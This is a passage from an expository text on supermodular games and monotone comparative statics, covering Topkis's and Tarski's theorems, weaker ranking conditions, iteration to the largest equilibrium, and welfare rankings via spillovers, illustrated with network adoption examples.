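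Reordering the choices can help here, as it did for two firms choosing quantities. If we rank dropping the old program above keeping it, learning the new program and dropping the old one reinforce each other. The best response then moves from the lowest action to the highest.

### Comparison with calculus

The older way to find how a best action changes is to differentiate the payoff. If x can be any number in the three-level example, the payoff x·s − x² is highest where its derivative s − 2x equals 0, so the best response is s/2, which rises by half a unit for each unit of s. More generally, the slope of the best response is the cross-derivative of the payoff with respect to x and s, divided by minus the second derivative with respect to x.

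This formula requires a smooth payoff that curves downwards in x and a single best action strictly inside the range. It doesn't apply when the only available levels are 0, 1 and 2, because the payoff then has no derivative in x.

The formula can even give the wrong sign. In the earlier example where each extra hour adds more than the last, a player who works x hours earns −3x + x²/2 + φ·x·s and can work up to 4 hours. Setting the derivative to 0 gives x = 3 − φ·s, which falls as s rises, but this x minimises the player's payoff. The best response jumps up from 0 to 4 hours when φ·s passes 1. Topkis's theorem gives the right direction because it compares the payoffs from different actions and doesn't use curvature.

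Calculus gives the size of the response, which the theorem does not. In the linear-quadratic game, for example, that size determines whether an equilibrium exists without a cap on effort.

### Weaker conditions

Increasing differences is a condition on the sizes of a player's gains, but a best response depends only on how the player ranks the available actions. Milgrom and Roberts use this to extend their results to some games that are not supermodular as written. They cite Reinganum's model of a patent race, which becomes supermodular when each payoff is replaced by its logarithm. Taking logarithms doesn't change any player's ranking, so the best responses stay the same.

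*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) replaces both parts of supermodularity with conditions on rankings. Single crossing replaces increasing differences. It requires that if moving to a higher action does not hurt at one parameter value, it does not hurt at any higher value, and if it strictly helps at the first value, it strictly helps at every higher one. Suppose the gain from moving from 0 to 1 is −1, then 2, then 1 as the parameter rises. Increasing differences fail because the gain drops from 2 to 1. Single crossing holds because the gain stays positive once it becomes positive, so the best action goes from 0 to 1 and stays there.

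For actions with several parts, the matching condition is quasi-supermodularity. If moving up from x ∧ y to x does not lower the payoff, then moving up from y to x ∨ y must not lower it either, and if the first move strictly raises the payoff, the second must too. Suppose an oven alone adds 2 to a bakery's profit, a baker alone adds 3, and both together add 4. The profit function is quasi-supermodular because each still adds something when the other is present, but it is not supermodular because each adds less than it would alone.

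These conditions suffice because the proofs above use increasing differences and supermodularity only to infer the sign of a gain in one comparison from its sign in another. When actions are single numbers, single crossing is also necessary for the best actions to rise whatever set of actions is available. If it fails for some pair of actions, the best choice fails to rise when only those two are available. The weaker conditions are less convenient because, as Vives and Vravosinos point out, they have no test in terms of derivatives, unlike supermodularity and increasing differences.

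Amir and Rietzke relax quasi-supermodularity further for comparisons between two situations. Neither situation's payoff has to be quasi-supermodular if some payoff "between" them is, meaning that single crossing holds from the lower payoff to the middle one and from the middle one to the higher. In one of their examples, a polluting firm chooses output and research spending, first under an emissions tax and then under a research subsidy. The middle payoff is the firm's profit with neither policy. The result is less helpful in games, because repeated best response from the top requires a largest best action at every step, and this weaker condition doesn't guarantee one.

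#### Interval dominance

Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, weaken single crossing by requiring it only for pairs of actions where the higher action is at least as good, at the lower parameter, as every action between the two.

Their example of a firm choosing its capacity shows the difference. Suppose the firm sells at a price of 10 and pays 2 per unit of capacity. Production costs nothing when demand is 4 and 7 per unit when demand is 10. The best capacity rises from 4 to 10. When demand is 4, capacities of 1 and 16 both earn 8. When demand is 10, a capacity of 1 earns 1 and a capacity of 16 loses 2. Single crossing therefore fails, although the best capacity has risen. The interval dominance condition does not apply to this pair because, when demand is 4, a capacity of 16 is worse than many of the capacities in between.

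Interval dominance guarantees that best actions rise when the available actions form an unbroken range, but not when some are missing from the middle. If the firm could build only 1 or 16 units, the two choices would be equally good at low demand, but 1 would be strictly better at high demand. In applications the range is often unbroken. For instance, Quah and Strulovici prove that a person deciding when to end a project will stop no earlier if the discount rate falls, even when income from the project switches repeatedly between positive and negative. Vives and Vravosinos cite Sobel (2019), which extends the main results on supermodular games to games based on interval dominance.

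#### Weak dominance

Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics*, start from a weaker comparison of sets, the weak set order. In this order, B is at least as high as A if every member of A has a member of B at or above it, and every member of B has a member of A at or below it. For example, {1, 3} is higher than {0, 2}. They show that, for sets closed under joins and meets, the strong order is equivalent to the weak one plus two further properties. Both properties treat A and B alike, so they don't help determine which set is higher. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) also favours the weak order, and attributes the popularity of the strong one to the neat theorems it yields.

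The matching condition on payoffs is weak dominance. Take two actions x and y, where x is not at or below y, and suppose that at the low parameter x is at least as good as both y and x ∧ y. Weak dominance requires that at the high parameter, x or x ∨ y is at least as good as y, and strictly better if the first preference is strict. Che and colleagues prove that weak dominance holds if and only if best actions rise in the weak set order for every set of available actions closed under joins and meets.

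When actions are single numbers, weak dominance is the same as single crossing, so it is not simply a weaker condition than interval dominance. It is more general than single crossing only when actions have several parts. Che and colleagues also define weak interval dominance, which combines the two relaxations.

When best responses rise only in the weak order, a largest best response may not exist. Suppose a player wants exactly one of two programs and does not care which. The best responses are (1,0) and (0,1), and neither is higher than the other. If the others' actions rise and the player's preferences stay the same, the set of best responses is at least as high as before in the weak order but not in the strong one, because the join (1,1) is not a best response. Che and colleagues prove that equilibria still exist under mild additional conditions. Their results cover price competition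 between firms with identical products, which the earlier theory did not.

### Adding payoffs over links

On a network, a player's payoff is often a sum over links, minus a cost. A condition on rankings, such as quasi-supermodularity, can hold for every term but fail for the sum. In the bakery example, suppose a baker now costs 2.5. Without the oven, the baker's contribution falls from 3 to 0.5, which is still positive, but with the oven it falls from 2 to −0.5. The payoff is no longer quasi-supermodular, even though the cost depends only on whether the bakery hires a baker.

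Single crossing breaks down in the same way. Suppose a player has neighbours A and B and is considering a move to a higher action. A moves up while B stays put:

| A's action | Gain on the link to A | Gain on the link to B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| High | 1 | −3 | −2 |

The link to A satisfies single crossing because the player's gain from moving up on that link stays positive. The link to B also satisfies it if the player's gain there stays negative whatever B does. But the total gain changes from positive to negative when A moves up, so the player moves down.

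A player's best action can fall when a neighbor's action rises if that rise shrinks the player's gain, on their shared link, from choosing a higher action. If the gain falls from p to q, and the higher action changes the rest of the player's payoff by minus the average of p and q, then the total gain is positive before the neighbor's action rises and negative after, so the player switches to the lower action. Increasing differences on each link rule this out, and no weaker condition on a link does so for every possible contribution from the rest of the payoff.

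A weaker condition can suffice if the terms of the sum are related. Quah and Strulovici (2010), in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, prove that the sum of two gains with single crossing also has single crossing, for all positive weights, if and only if the following ratio never rises with the parameter. Wherever one gain is positive and the other negative, the ratio is the size of the negative gain divided by the positive one. In the table, it rises from 0.6 to 3. If A and B always moved together, and the gains changed from 5 and −3 to 4 and −2, the ratio would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 and the condition would hold. But neighbours on a network can move separately. If only A moves, the gains become 4 and −3, and the ratio rises to 0.75. With weights of 0.7 on the link to A and 1 on the link to B, the total then changes from 0.5 to −0.2, and the player's best response falls.

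## Why is there always a largest equilibrium, and how does repeated best response find it?

In a supermodular game, a player's largest best response never falls when others raise their actions. We can therefore find the largest equilibrium by starting every player at their highest action and repeatedly replacing actions with largest best responses until nothing changes. For finite games, the proof that this works also shows that a largest equilibrium exists.

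### Working down from the top

In a supermodular game with finitely many players and actions, let B(x) be the profile in which every player takes their largest best response to the others' actions in profile x. We write x ≤ y if no player's action is higher in x than in y. By Topkis's theorem, x ≤ y implies B(x) ≤ B(y). If x = B(x), every player is playing a best response, so x is an equilibrium.

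Let x⁰ be the highest profile, and let x¹ = B(x⁰), x² = B(x¹) and so on. No profile is above x⁰, so x¹ ≤ x⁰. Applying B to both sides gives x² ≤ x¹, applying it again gives x³ ≤ x², and the pattern continues. Players therefore only move down or stay put. With finitely many actions they cannot move down forever, so the procedure stops at a profile with x = B(x).

To see that this equilibrium is the largest, let e be any equilibrium. Then e ≤ x⁰. Now suppose that e ≤ xᵏ for some step k. Each player's action in e is a best response to the others' actions in e, so it is at most the largest one, and therefore e ≤ B(e). Since e ≤ xᵏ, we also have B(e) ≤ B(xᵏ) = xᵏ⁺¹, so e ≤ xᵏ⁺¹. By induction, e is at or below every profile in the sequence, including the last.

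In the eight-player game, the procedure stops after two rounds of changes:

| Round | Adopters | Adopters with fewer than two adopting neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | none |

Player 8 leaves because it has only one neighbour. Player 7 then has only one remaining neighbour, player 6, so it leaves too. Player 6 still has players 4 and 5 as neighbours, so no one else leaves, and {1,2,3,4,5,6} is the largest equilibrium.

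Bottom-up iteration starts from the lowest profile and uses smallest best responses. The same proof with the inequalities reversed shows that it ends at the smallest equilibrium. In the eight-player game, nobody moves from the lowest profile, because a player without adopting neighbours does not want to adopt.

When players have more than one best response, they should choose the largest, because otherwise the process can miss the largest equilibrium. For example, suppose two players are linked in the earlier game with levels 0, 1 and 2, where the best response to level 2 is 1, and levels 0 and 1 are both best responses to level 1. Both (0,0) and (1,1) are equilibria, and (1,1) is the largest. Starting from (2,2), players who choose their largest best response move to (1,1) and stop, while players who choose their smallest move to (1,1) and then to (0,0).

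Players do not have to update at the same time. Suppose B(x) ≤ x and one player switches to their action in B(x). The new profile x′ lies between B(x) and x, so B(x′) ≤ B(x) ≤ x′, and the next player to update will also either lower their action or keep it. As long as every player who wants to move eventually gets a turn, the procedure ends at the same equilibrium.

The procedure can also start from any profile x with B(x) ≤ x, and by the same argument it reaches the largest equilibrium at or below x. For example, if players 1, 2, 3 and 7 start as adopters in the eight-player game, player 7 leaves and the procedure stops at {1,2,3}. But if some players want to move up and others down, simultaneous updating may never stop. Two colleagues who start at (1,0) in the file-sharing game and always respond to each other's last action will alternate between (1,0) and (0,1) forever.

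### Tarski's theorem

The existence of a largest equilibrium also follows from a general theorem about lattices, which Tarski proved in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955). He and Bronisław Knaster had proved a version for families of sets in 1927, and Topkis applied the general theorem to supermodular games in 1979.

Let f be a function from a complete lattice to itself such that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). A fixed point of f is an element x with f(x) = x. By Tarski's theorem, f has a fixed point, its fixed points form a complete lattice, and the largest one is the join of all elements x with x ≤ f(x).

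To prove the formula for the largest fixed point, let u be that join. Every x with x ≤ f(x) is at or below u, so x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). This makes f(u) an upper bound of these elements, and since u is the least upper bound, u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)). So f(u) is one of the elements in the join, which means f(u) ≤ u, and hence f(u) = u. Every other fixed point satisfies x ≤ f(x) and is therefore at or below u.

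In a game, we take f to be B, so the condition x ≤ B(x) means that no player's largest best response is below their current action. The largest equilibrium is the largest profile with this property. In the eight-player game, a set of adopters has this property if each member has at least two neighbours in the set, and {1,2,3,4,5,6} is the largest such set.

The formula is useful for showing that particular players adopt. Players 1, 2 and 3 each have two neighbours in their triangle, so all three adopt in the largest equilibrium, whatever the rest of the network looks like. But finding the whole equilibrium from the formula requires collecting every profile with x ≤ B(x), which could mean checking all 256 profiles. Echenique (2003), in *A Short and Constructive Proof of Tarski's Fixed-Point Theorem*, calls Tarski's proof "beautiful and elegant, but non-constructive", and proves the theorem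 by iteration instead.

A lattice must be complete to guarantee that every increasing function from it to itself has a fixed point, a converse of Tarski's theorem that he attributes to Anne Davis. For example, the linear-quadratic game without a cap on effort has no highest profile, so its set of profiles is not a complete lattice, and the game may have no equilibrium.

### Infinitely many actions

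With infinitely many actions, top-down iteration may go on forever. Suppose two linked players play the linear-quadratic game with a = 1, φ = 0.5 and a cap of 10 hours. Each player's best response is 1 plus half the other's hours, so both players start at 10 and move to 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. Their hours converge to the equilibrium of 2 each but never reach it, because each round only halves the remaining distance.

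The limit is an equilibrium here because payoffs change continuously. Suppose instead that player i earns x_i·g − x_i²/2, where g is 1 plus half the other player's hours if the other player works more than 2 hours, and 0 otherwise. Player i's best response is g. Payoffs still have increasing differences, because g never falls when the other player works more. Starting from 10, the players' hours follow the same sequence as before and approach 2. But the best response to exactly 2 hours is 0, so the limit is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players work 0 hours.

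Milgrom and Roberts rule this out by requiring each payoff to be continuous in the others' actions. If some player had a better action at the limit, then by continuity that action would also have been better than the player's actual choice in some late round, which is impossible because the player chose a best response in every round.

Without continuity, a largest equilibrium still exists as long as each player always has a largest best response and it never falls when the other players' actions rise. Iteration can still find this equilibrium if it continues from the limit. In the last example, the players would go from 2 to 0 and stop there. *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) proves Tarski's theorem using such transfinite iteration, in which the steps continue past the limit of an infinite sequence, repeatedly if necessary. Echenique gives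 a much shorter proof along the same lines and shows that, with continuity, one infinite sequence is enough.

### Mixed and correlated equilibria

The largest and smallest equilibria also limit what players may do outside pure equilibria. One action strictly dominates another if it earns the player more whatever the others do. A player who maximises their payoff never takes a dominated action. Deleting dominated actions may leave further actions dominated, so the deletion can continue in rounds.

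In the eight-player game, staying out strictly dominates adopting for player 8, who would earn at most −0.5 by adopting. Once we delete that action, player 7 can have at most one adopting neighbour, so staying out dominates adopting for player 7 as well. The deletion stops there because each of the other six players would want to adopt if the other five did and stay out if nobody else did.

The players lose their high actions in the same order as in top-down iteration. Milgrom and Roberts prove in their Theorem 5 that in any supermodular game, each player has a largest and a smallest action that survive repeated deletion. The largest surviving actions together form the largest equilibrium, and the smallest form the smallest equilibrium.

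The main step of the proof is simplest to write out for actions that are single numbers. Let h be a profile that lies at or above all remaining profiles, let b be a player's largest best response to h, and let a be any action above b. Action a earns strictly less than b against h, because b is the largest best response. By increasing differences, the gain from moving up from b to a is no larger when the others play lower actions than in h. So a earns strictly less than b against every remaining profile, which means b strictly dominates a. Each round of deletion therefore removes everything above B(h) and, by the same argument in reverse, everything below the smallest best responses to the lowest remaining profile. Equilibrium actions survive every round, because a best response to remaining actions cannot be strictly dominated.

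This result extends the bounds to mixed equilibria, correlated equilibria and rationalizable actions. In a mixed equilibrium, players randomise only among best responses, so they never use an action that repeated deletion removes. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random and privately recommends to each player their action in it, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. Nobody would follow a recommendation to take a dominated action, so the same bounds apply. Rationalizable actions are those a player could justify by a belief about opponents who can justify their own actions in the same way.

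The eight-player game has a mixed equilibrium in which players 1, 2 and 3 each adopt with probability 3/4 and everyone else stays out. Each player in this triangle expects 1.5 neighbours to adopt and is indifferent between adopting and staying out. The game also has a correlated equilibrium in which a mediator tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend adoption to {1,2,3} or to {4,5,6}. Players 7 and 8 never adopt in either equilibrium.

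The bounds can be wide. In the eight-player game they leave 64 of the 256 profiles, and only four of those 64 are pure equilibria. If the highest and lowest profiles are both equilibria, as in the two-colleague game, the bounds don't exclude any profiles.

#### Games with a single solution

If the largest and smallest equilibria coincide, only one action survives for each player. The game then has no other equilibrium, whether pure, mixed or correlated. In the linear-quadratic example with two players, each round of deletion narrows the range of surviving hours:

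| Round | Lowest surviving hours | Highest surviving hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.5 |

Both columns approach 2, so 2 hours each is the only solution. Milgrom and Roberts use the same reasoning for price competition with several standard forms of demand. Those games have only one pure equilibrium, so they have no other equilibrium, mixed or correlated.

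Checking for uniqueness is easier if the game is symmetric, meaning that swapping the players' roles changes nothing. In the largest equilibrium, everyone then takes the same action, and the same is true of the smallest. So if there is only one equilibrium in which everyone takes the same action, there are no other equilibria of any kind. In the linear-quadratic game with n players all linked to one another, one can therefore solve for a single common number of hours instead of n numbers at once.

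#### Mixed strategies as a lattice

*Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique, 2000) shows that when each action is a single number, a supermodular game remains supermodular if players can randomise. One randomisation ranks above another if, for every level, it is at least as likely to give an action at or above that level. Under this ranking, the equilibria, both mixed and pure, form a complete lattice whose largest and smallest members are pure. In the two-colleague game, for example, the equilibrium in which both adopt with probability one half lies between the two pure ones.

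When actions have several parts, lotteries over them no longer form a lattice. Suppose a worker can have either, both or neither of two programs. One lottery gives both programs or neither with equal probability, and another gives only the first or only the second with equal probability. A lottery that gives neither program or only the first with equal probability lies below both of these, and so does one that gives neither or only the second. These two lower lotteries can't be ranked against each other, and no lottery below the original two is higher than either of them, so the original two have no greatest lower bound.

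Che, Kim and Kojima (2019, revised 2026) avoid this problem in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* by replacing lattices with a weaker structure, the pseudo lattice. Any two elements of a pseudo lattice must have at least one minimal upper bound and at least one maximal lower bound, but they may have several of each. The worker's lotteries meet this condition. They generalise Tarski's theorem to pseudo lattices and show that the largest and smallest pure equilibria still bound all mixed ones. Their proof does not need continuous payoffs, so it covers price competition in which a slightly lower price captures the whole market.

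Che and colleagues also apply the theorem to perfect equilibria, which are the limits of equilibria in games where players take every action with at least a small probability, as if by mistake. Suppose adopting alone gives a payoff of -1, while adopting together and not adopting both give 0. Both players adopting is an equilibrium, but it is not perfect, because even a small chance that the other player fails to adopt makes adopting worse than not adopting. So the largest perfect equilibrium can be lower than the largest equilibrium. They show that, in a broad class of supermodular games, perfect equilibria in pure strategies exist and the set of perfect equilibria moves up when the gains from higher actions rise.

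### When the gains from higher actions rise

Topkis's theorem describes how one player responds to a change. In a game, that response can lead other players to respond in turn, and Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 6 describes the resulting effect on the largest and smallest equilibria. Suppose payoffs depend on a parameter t, and each player's payoff has increasing differences in their own action and t. Then when t rises, each player's action in the largest equilibrium rises or stays the same, and so does their action in the smallest equilibrium.

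The proof uses Tarski's formula. Let e be the largest equilibrium at t, and let t′ be higher than t. Largest best responses do not fall when the parameter rises, so e = B_t(e) ≤ B_t′(e). So e is one of the profiles with x ≤ B_t′(x). The largest equilibrium at t′ is the highest of these profiles, so it is at least e. The proof for the smallest equilibrium is symmetric.

In the eight-player game, let the cost of adopting vary instead of being fixed at 1.5. A lower cost raises the gain from adopting:

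| Cost of adopting | Adopting neighbours needed | Largest equilibrium | Smallest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3 | nobody | nobody |
| 1.5 | 2 | {1,2,3,4,5,6} | nobody |
| 0.9 | 1 | everyone | nobody |
| −0.1 | 0 | everyone | everyone |

At a cost of 2.1, a player adopts only if at least three neighbours do. Only players 3, 4 and 6 have that many neighbours, and none of them can have three who adopt. The smallest equilibrium changes only when the cost falls below 0, which could happen if the program were also useful to someone working alone.

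A change that directly affects only one player can also enlarge the largest equilibrium. If the cost falls to 0.9 for player 8 alone, player 8 is willing to adopt when player 7 does. Player 7 then has two adopting neighbours, so the largest equilibrium grows from six adopters to eight.

The theorem covers only the largest and smallest equilibria, and other equilibria can move in the opposite direction. In the two-colleague game, if one colleague adopts with probability p, the other earns p minus the cost on average by adopting. Players randomise only when indifferent, so p equals the cost in the mixed equilibrium. Lowering the cost from 0.5 to 0.4 therefore lowers the probability of adoption from 0.5 to 0.4, even though adopting has become more attractive. Vives and Vravosinos cite a result by Echenique that an equilibrium is unstable if it varies continuously with the parameter but does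 not rise with it. They also note that if players start from any pure equilibrium and repeatedly best-respond after the parameter rises, they end up at an equilibrium that is at least as high.

### Joins and meets of equilibria

There may be many other equilibria between the largest and the smallest. Zhou (1994) proved in *The set of Nash equilibria of a supermodular game is a complete lattice* that any set of equilibria has a least equilibrium above all its members and a greatest equilibrium below them all. We can call these the true join and the true meet, to distinguish them from the ordinary join and meet, which combine actions player by player and need not be equilibria.

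Suppose the eight-player game has a ninth player, linked to players 3 and 4, with the same payoffs as everyone else. The profiles {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} are still equilibria, but in their union both of player 9's neighbours adopt, so player 9 wants to adopt too. The join of the two profiles in the lattice of equilibria is therefore {1,2,3,4,5,6,9}.

The new player also creates a third triangle, {3,4,9}, which is an equilibrium by itself. It shares player 3 with {1,2,3}, so the ordinary meet of these two equilibria is the profile in which only player 3 adopts. That profile is not an equilibrium, because player 3 does not want to adopt alone. In the true meet nobody adopts, even though player 3 adopts in both equilibria.

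Neary shows how to construct the true join and meet with two one-directional processes. In contagion up, only players whose best response is above their current action may move. In contagion down, only players whose best response is below it may move. Starting from the ordinary join, contagion up leads to the true join, and starting from the ordinary meet, contagion down leads to the true meet:

| Equilibria | Ordinary join | True join | Ordinary meet | True meet |
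|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} | {1,2,3,4,5,6} | {1,2,3,4,5,6,9} | nobody | nobody |
| {1,2,3} and {3,4,9} | {1,2,3,4,9} | {1,2,3,4,9} | {3} | nobody |

Neary's proof for the meet assumes two actions and unique best responses. Let z be the ordinary meet of two equilibria. A player who takes the low action in z also takes it in at least one of the two equilibria. The others' actions in z are no higher than in that equilibrium, so the player still prefers the low action, and nobody wants to move up from z. As players move down, the low action only becomes more attractive, so nobody wants to move up later either. The downward moves therefore stop at an equilibrium. Any equilibrium below the original two is also at or below z, and contagion down cannot pass it, for the same reason that top-down iteration cannot pass an equilibrium. The end point is thus the greatest equilibrium below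 both. The proof for the join is the mirror image. Neary notes that the construction also works with more than two actions if they have a single order and best responses are unique.

#### Ties and other extensions

Ties between best responses require more care. If payoffs are the same whatever anyone does, every profile is an equilibrium, so the true join of two equilibria is their ordinary join. From there, largest best responses would take the players straight to the highest profile, while smallest best responses would take them to the lowest. Echenique's constructive proof suggests a rule that works in finite games. Starting from the ordinary join, each player repeatedly takes the smallest best response that is not below their action in that join, and this leads to the true join.

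Zhou's proof handles ties by extending Tarski's theorem from functions to sets of best responses. In *Generalization of Zhou Fixed Point Theorem*, Yu (2024) restates the two main conditions for this extension. The set of best responses must rise in the strong set order, and it must contain the join and meet of any collection of its members. Yu weakens both conditions and uses the result to drop the requirement that payoffs be continuous in the others' actions. The only continuity requirement left is that a player's payoff must not drop suddenly as the player's own action reaches a limit.

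Yu's result also covers rules that link the players' choices, provided that the join and meet of any two allowed profiles are also allowed. For example, player 7 might be able to adopt only if player 6 does. If two profiles obey this rule, so do their join and meet. The earlier rule that two players share a single licence violates this condition.

*Games with complementarities* gives one set of conditions for a largest and a smallest equilibrium to exist, and a stronger set for the equilibria to form a full lattice. Top-down iteration uses only the largest best responses and bottom-up iteration only the smallest, so neither depends on the best responses in between.

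*The equilibrium set of two-player games with complementarities is a sublattice* (Echenique, 2003) shows that when there are two players whose actions are single numbers, the ordinary join and meet of two equilibria are always equilibria. Suppose (a, b) and (a′, b′) are equilibria with a > a′ and b < b′, so their join is (a, b′). Player 1's best responses include a when player 2 chooses b, and a′ when player 2 chooses the higher action b′. By Topkis's theorem, a, the higher of the two, is also a best response to b′. The same argument shows that b′ is a best response to a, and similar arguments cover the meet. With more players, the argument can fail because someone may face a combination of others' actions that occurs in neither equilibrium, as player 9 does when players 3 and 4 both adopt.

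## When is the largest equilibrium the best one for everyone?

The largest equilibrium of a supermodular game need not be good for the players, because the definition restricts only how much a player gains by changing their own action. If we add to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on what the others do, these gains don't change, so the best responses and equilibria stay the same. But the added amount can change how that player ranks the equilibria.

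Suppose each player in the eight-player game loses 1 for every adopting neighbour, whether or not the player adopts. With m adopting neighbours, an adopter earns m − 1.5 − m = −1.5 and a non-adopter earns −m. The gain from adopting is still m − 1.5, so the game has the same four equilibria. In the largest equilibrium, players 1 to 6 earn −1.5 each, player 7 earns −1 and player 8 earns 0. In the smallest, nobody adopts and everyone earns 0. Seven players therefore prefer the smallest equilibrium to the largest, and player 8 is indifferent.

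### Positive spillovers

*Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) distinguishes strategic complementarity from spillovers, which occur when one player's action changes another player's payoff. A game has positive spillovers if no player's payoff falls when others raise their actions, and negative spillovers if no player's payoff rises when they do.

Theorem 7 of Milgrom and Roberts uses spillovers to rank equilibria. Let y and z be two equilibria of a supermodular game with z ≤ y. If player i's payoff from playing i's lowest action never falls when the other players raise their actions, then player i earns at least as much in y as in z.

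Milgrom and Roberts omit the proof as obvious, and it is short. Since y_i is a best response to y₋ᵢ,

u_i(y_i, y₋ᵢ) ≥ u_i(z_i, y₋ᵢ).

By increasing differences, moving up from ℓ_i to z_i gains at least as much against y₋ᵢ as against z₋ᵢ:

u_i(z_i, y₋ᵢ) − u_i(ℓ_i, y₋ᵢ) ≥ u_i(z_i, z₋ᵢ) − u_i(ℓ_i, z₋ᵢ).

By assumption, u_i(ℓ_i, y₋ᵢ) ≥ u_i(ℓ_i, z₋ᵢ). Adding this to the previous inequality gives u_i(z_i, y₋ᵢ) ≥ u_i(z_i, z₋ᵢ). Player i therefore earns at least as much in y as in z.

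The step that uses increasing differences works for any action in place of z_i. So if spillovers in a supermodular game are positive at a player's lowest action, they are positive at all of that player's actions, and we need to check only the lowest. The condition holds in the eight-player game because staying out always gives a payoff of 0. It also holds in the linear-quadratic game, where a player who works 0 hours gets a payoff of 0 whatever the neighbours do.

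If spillovers are positive at every action, two inequalities show that everyone is at least as well off in an equilibrium y as in any smaller equilibrium z: u_i(y_i, y₋ᵢ) ≥ u_i(z_i, y₋ᵢ) ≥ u_i(z_i, z₋ᵢ). The first holds because y_i is a best response to y₋ᵢ, and the second because spillovers are positive. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) uses this shorter argument for a game between content creators. The argument does not use increasing differences, but without supermodularity there may be no largest equilibrium.

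When the condition holds for every player, the largest equilibrium is Pareto-best and the smallest is Pareto-worst. In price competition, for example, all firms prefer the equilibrium with the highest prices. "Everyone" means the players, which in this example excludes the firms' customers.

The payoffs in the eight-player game are:

| Adopters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
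| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| {4,5,6} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| {1,2,3,4,5,6} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Players 3 and 4 gain most from the largest equilibrium because the link between them benefits them only when both triangles adopt. The theorem does not rank the equilibria {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} against each other because neither set contains the other, and the players in each triangle prefer the equilibrium in which they adopt. All six players like the largest equilibrium at least as much as either of these.

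Players 7 and 8 earn 0 in every equilibrium, which is consistent with the theorem because it allows ties. Langtry and colleagues show that the largest equilibrium Pareto-dominates every other equilibrium in adopt-or-not games where every player, including those who stay out, strictly gains when a neighbour adopts. The eight-player game doesn't meet this stricter condition, but the table shows that its largest equilibrium still Pareto-dominates the other three.

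### Negative spillovers

By symmetry, if a player's payoff from their highest action never rises when the others raise their actions, that player likes lower equilibria at least as much as higher ones. This follows from reversing the order of every player's actions. The game is still supermodular, but the highest action is now the lowest and the smallest equilibrium is now the largest, so the previous theorem applies.

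Milgrom and Roberts model an arms race in which a country with x weapons, facing a rival with x′, gets a payoff of B(x − x′) − C(x), where B is the benefit of having more weapons than the rival and C is the cost of the weapons. The game is supermodular if B is concave, meaning that falling further behind hurts more than getting further ahead helps.

For example, suppose two rival countries each choose whether to arm at a cost of 1. Equal strength is worth 0, an advantage is worth 0.5 and a disadvantage is worth −2. Arming changes a country's payoff from 0 to −0.5 if its rival is unarmed, and from −2 to −1 if its rival is armed. Each country therefore gains by arming only if the other arms, so both arming and neither arming are equilibria. The countries are equally strong in either case, but each pays 1 for weapons in the larger equilibrium, so the smallest equilibrium is the best for both.

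In *Social Status in Networks*, Immorlica, Kranton and colleagues (2017) study people on a network who take costly actions that bring both direct benefits and status. They similarly find that the highest equilibrium is the most inefficient.

Social media may also have negative spillovers, because people who stay off a platform can lose out when their friends join. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students to estimate the welfare effects of TikTok and Instagram, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Users benefited according to the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, but the estimate became negative once the researchers accounted for the harm to non-users. They describe a "product market trap" in which active users would prefer the platform not to exist. Players 1 to 6 are in such a trap in the version of the eight-player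 game where each adopting neighbour lowers a player's payoff by 1. In the largest equilibrium, each would lose by dropping out alone, but all would be better off if nobody adopted.

### When players disagree about the best equilibrium

If some players benefit when others raise their actions and the rest lose, then by Theorem 7 the players who benefit like the largest equilibrium most and the smallest least. The players who lose have the opposite preference.

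The book-buying game for four friends in a line, A-B-C-D, is an example. Recall that buying is the higher action for A and C, while not buying is the higher action for B and D. Suppose access to a book is worth 1, whether a friend's or one's own, and buying costs 0.4:

| Equilibrium | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C buy (largest) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A and D buy | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
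| B and D buy (smallest) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Everyone has access to a book in all three equilibria, so the friends disagree only about who should pay. B and D like the largest equilibrium most because A and C pay, and A and C like the smallest most because B and D pay. Milgrom and Roberts describe a similar conflict between two oil companies that own neighbouring tracts. A company that drills early gives the other free information about whether there is oil, so each prefers the equilibrium in which the other drills early most often.

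#### Matching with opposed tastes

Neighbours who all want to match can also disagree about which action to match on. Suppose the players in the eight-player network choose between an old program and a new one, with the new one as the higher action. Players 1, 2 and 3 prefer the new program, and the others prefer the old one. For each neighbour who makes the same choice, a player earns 2 if they chose the program they prefer and 1 if they chose the other. They earn nothing from a neighbour who chooses differently.

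When a neighbour switches to the new program, a player's gain from choosing it rises by 3, whichever program they prefer. The game is therefore supermodular. But the neighbour's switch hurts a player who uses the old program and helps one who uses the new program, so neither version of Theorem 7 applies. The payoffs in three of the equilibria are:

| Equilibrium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
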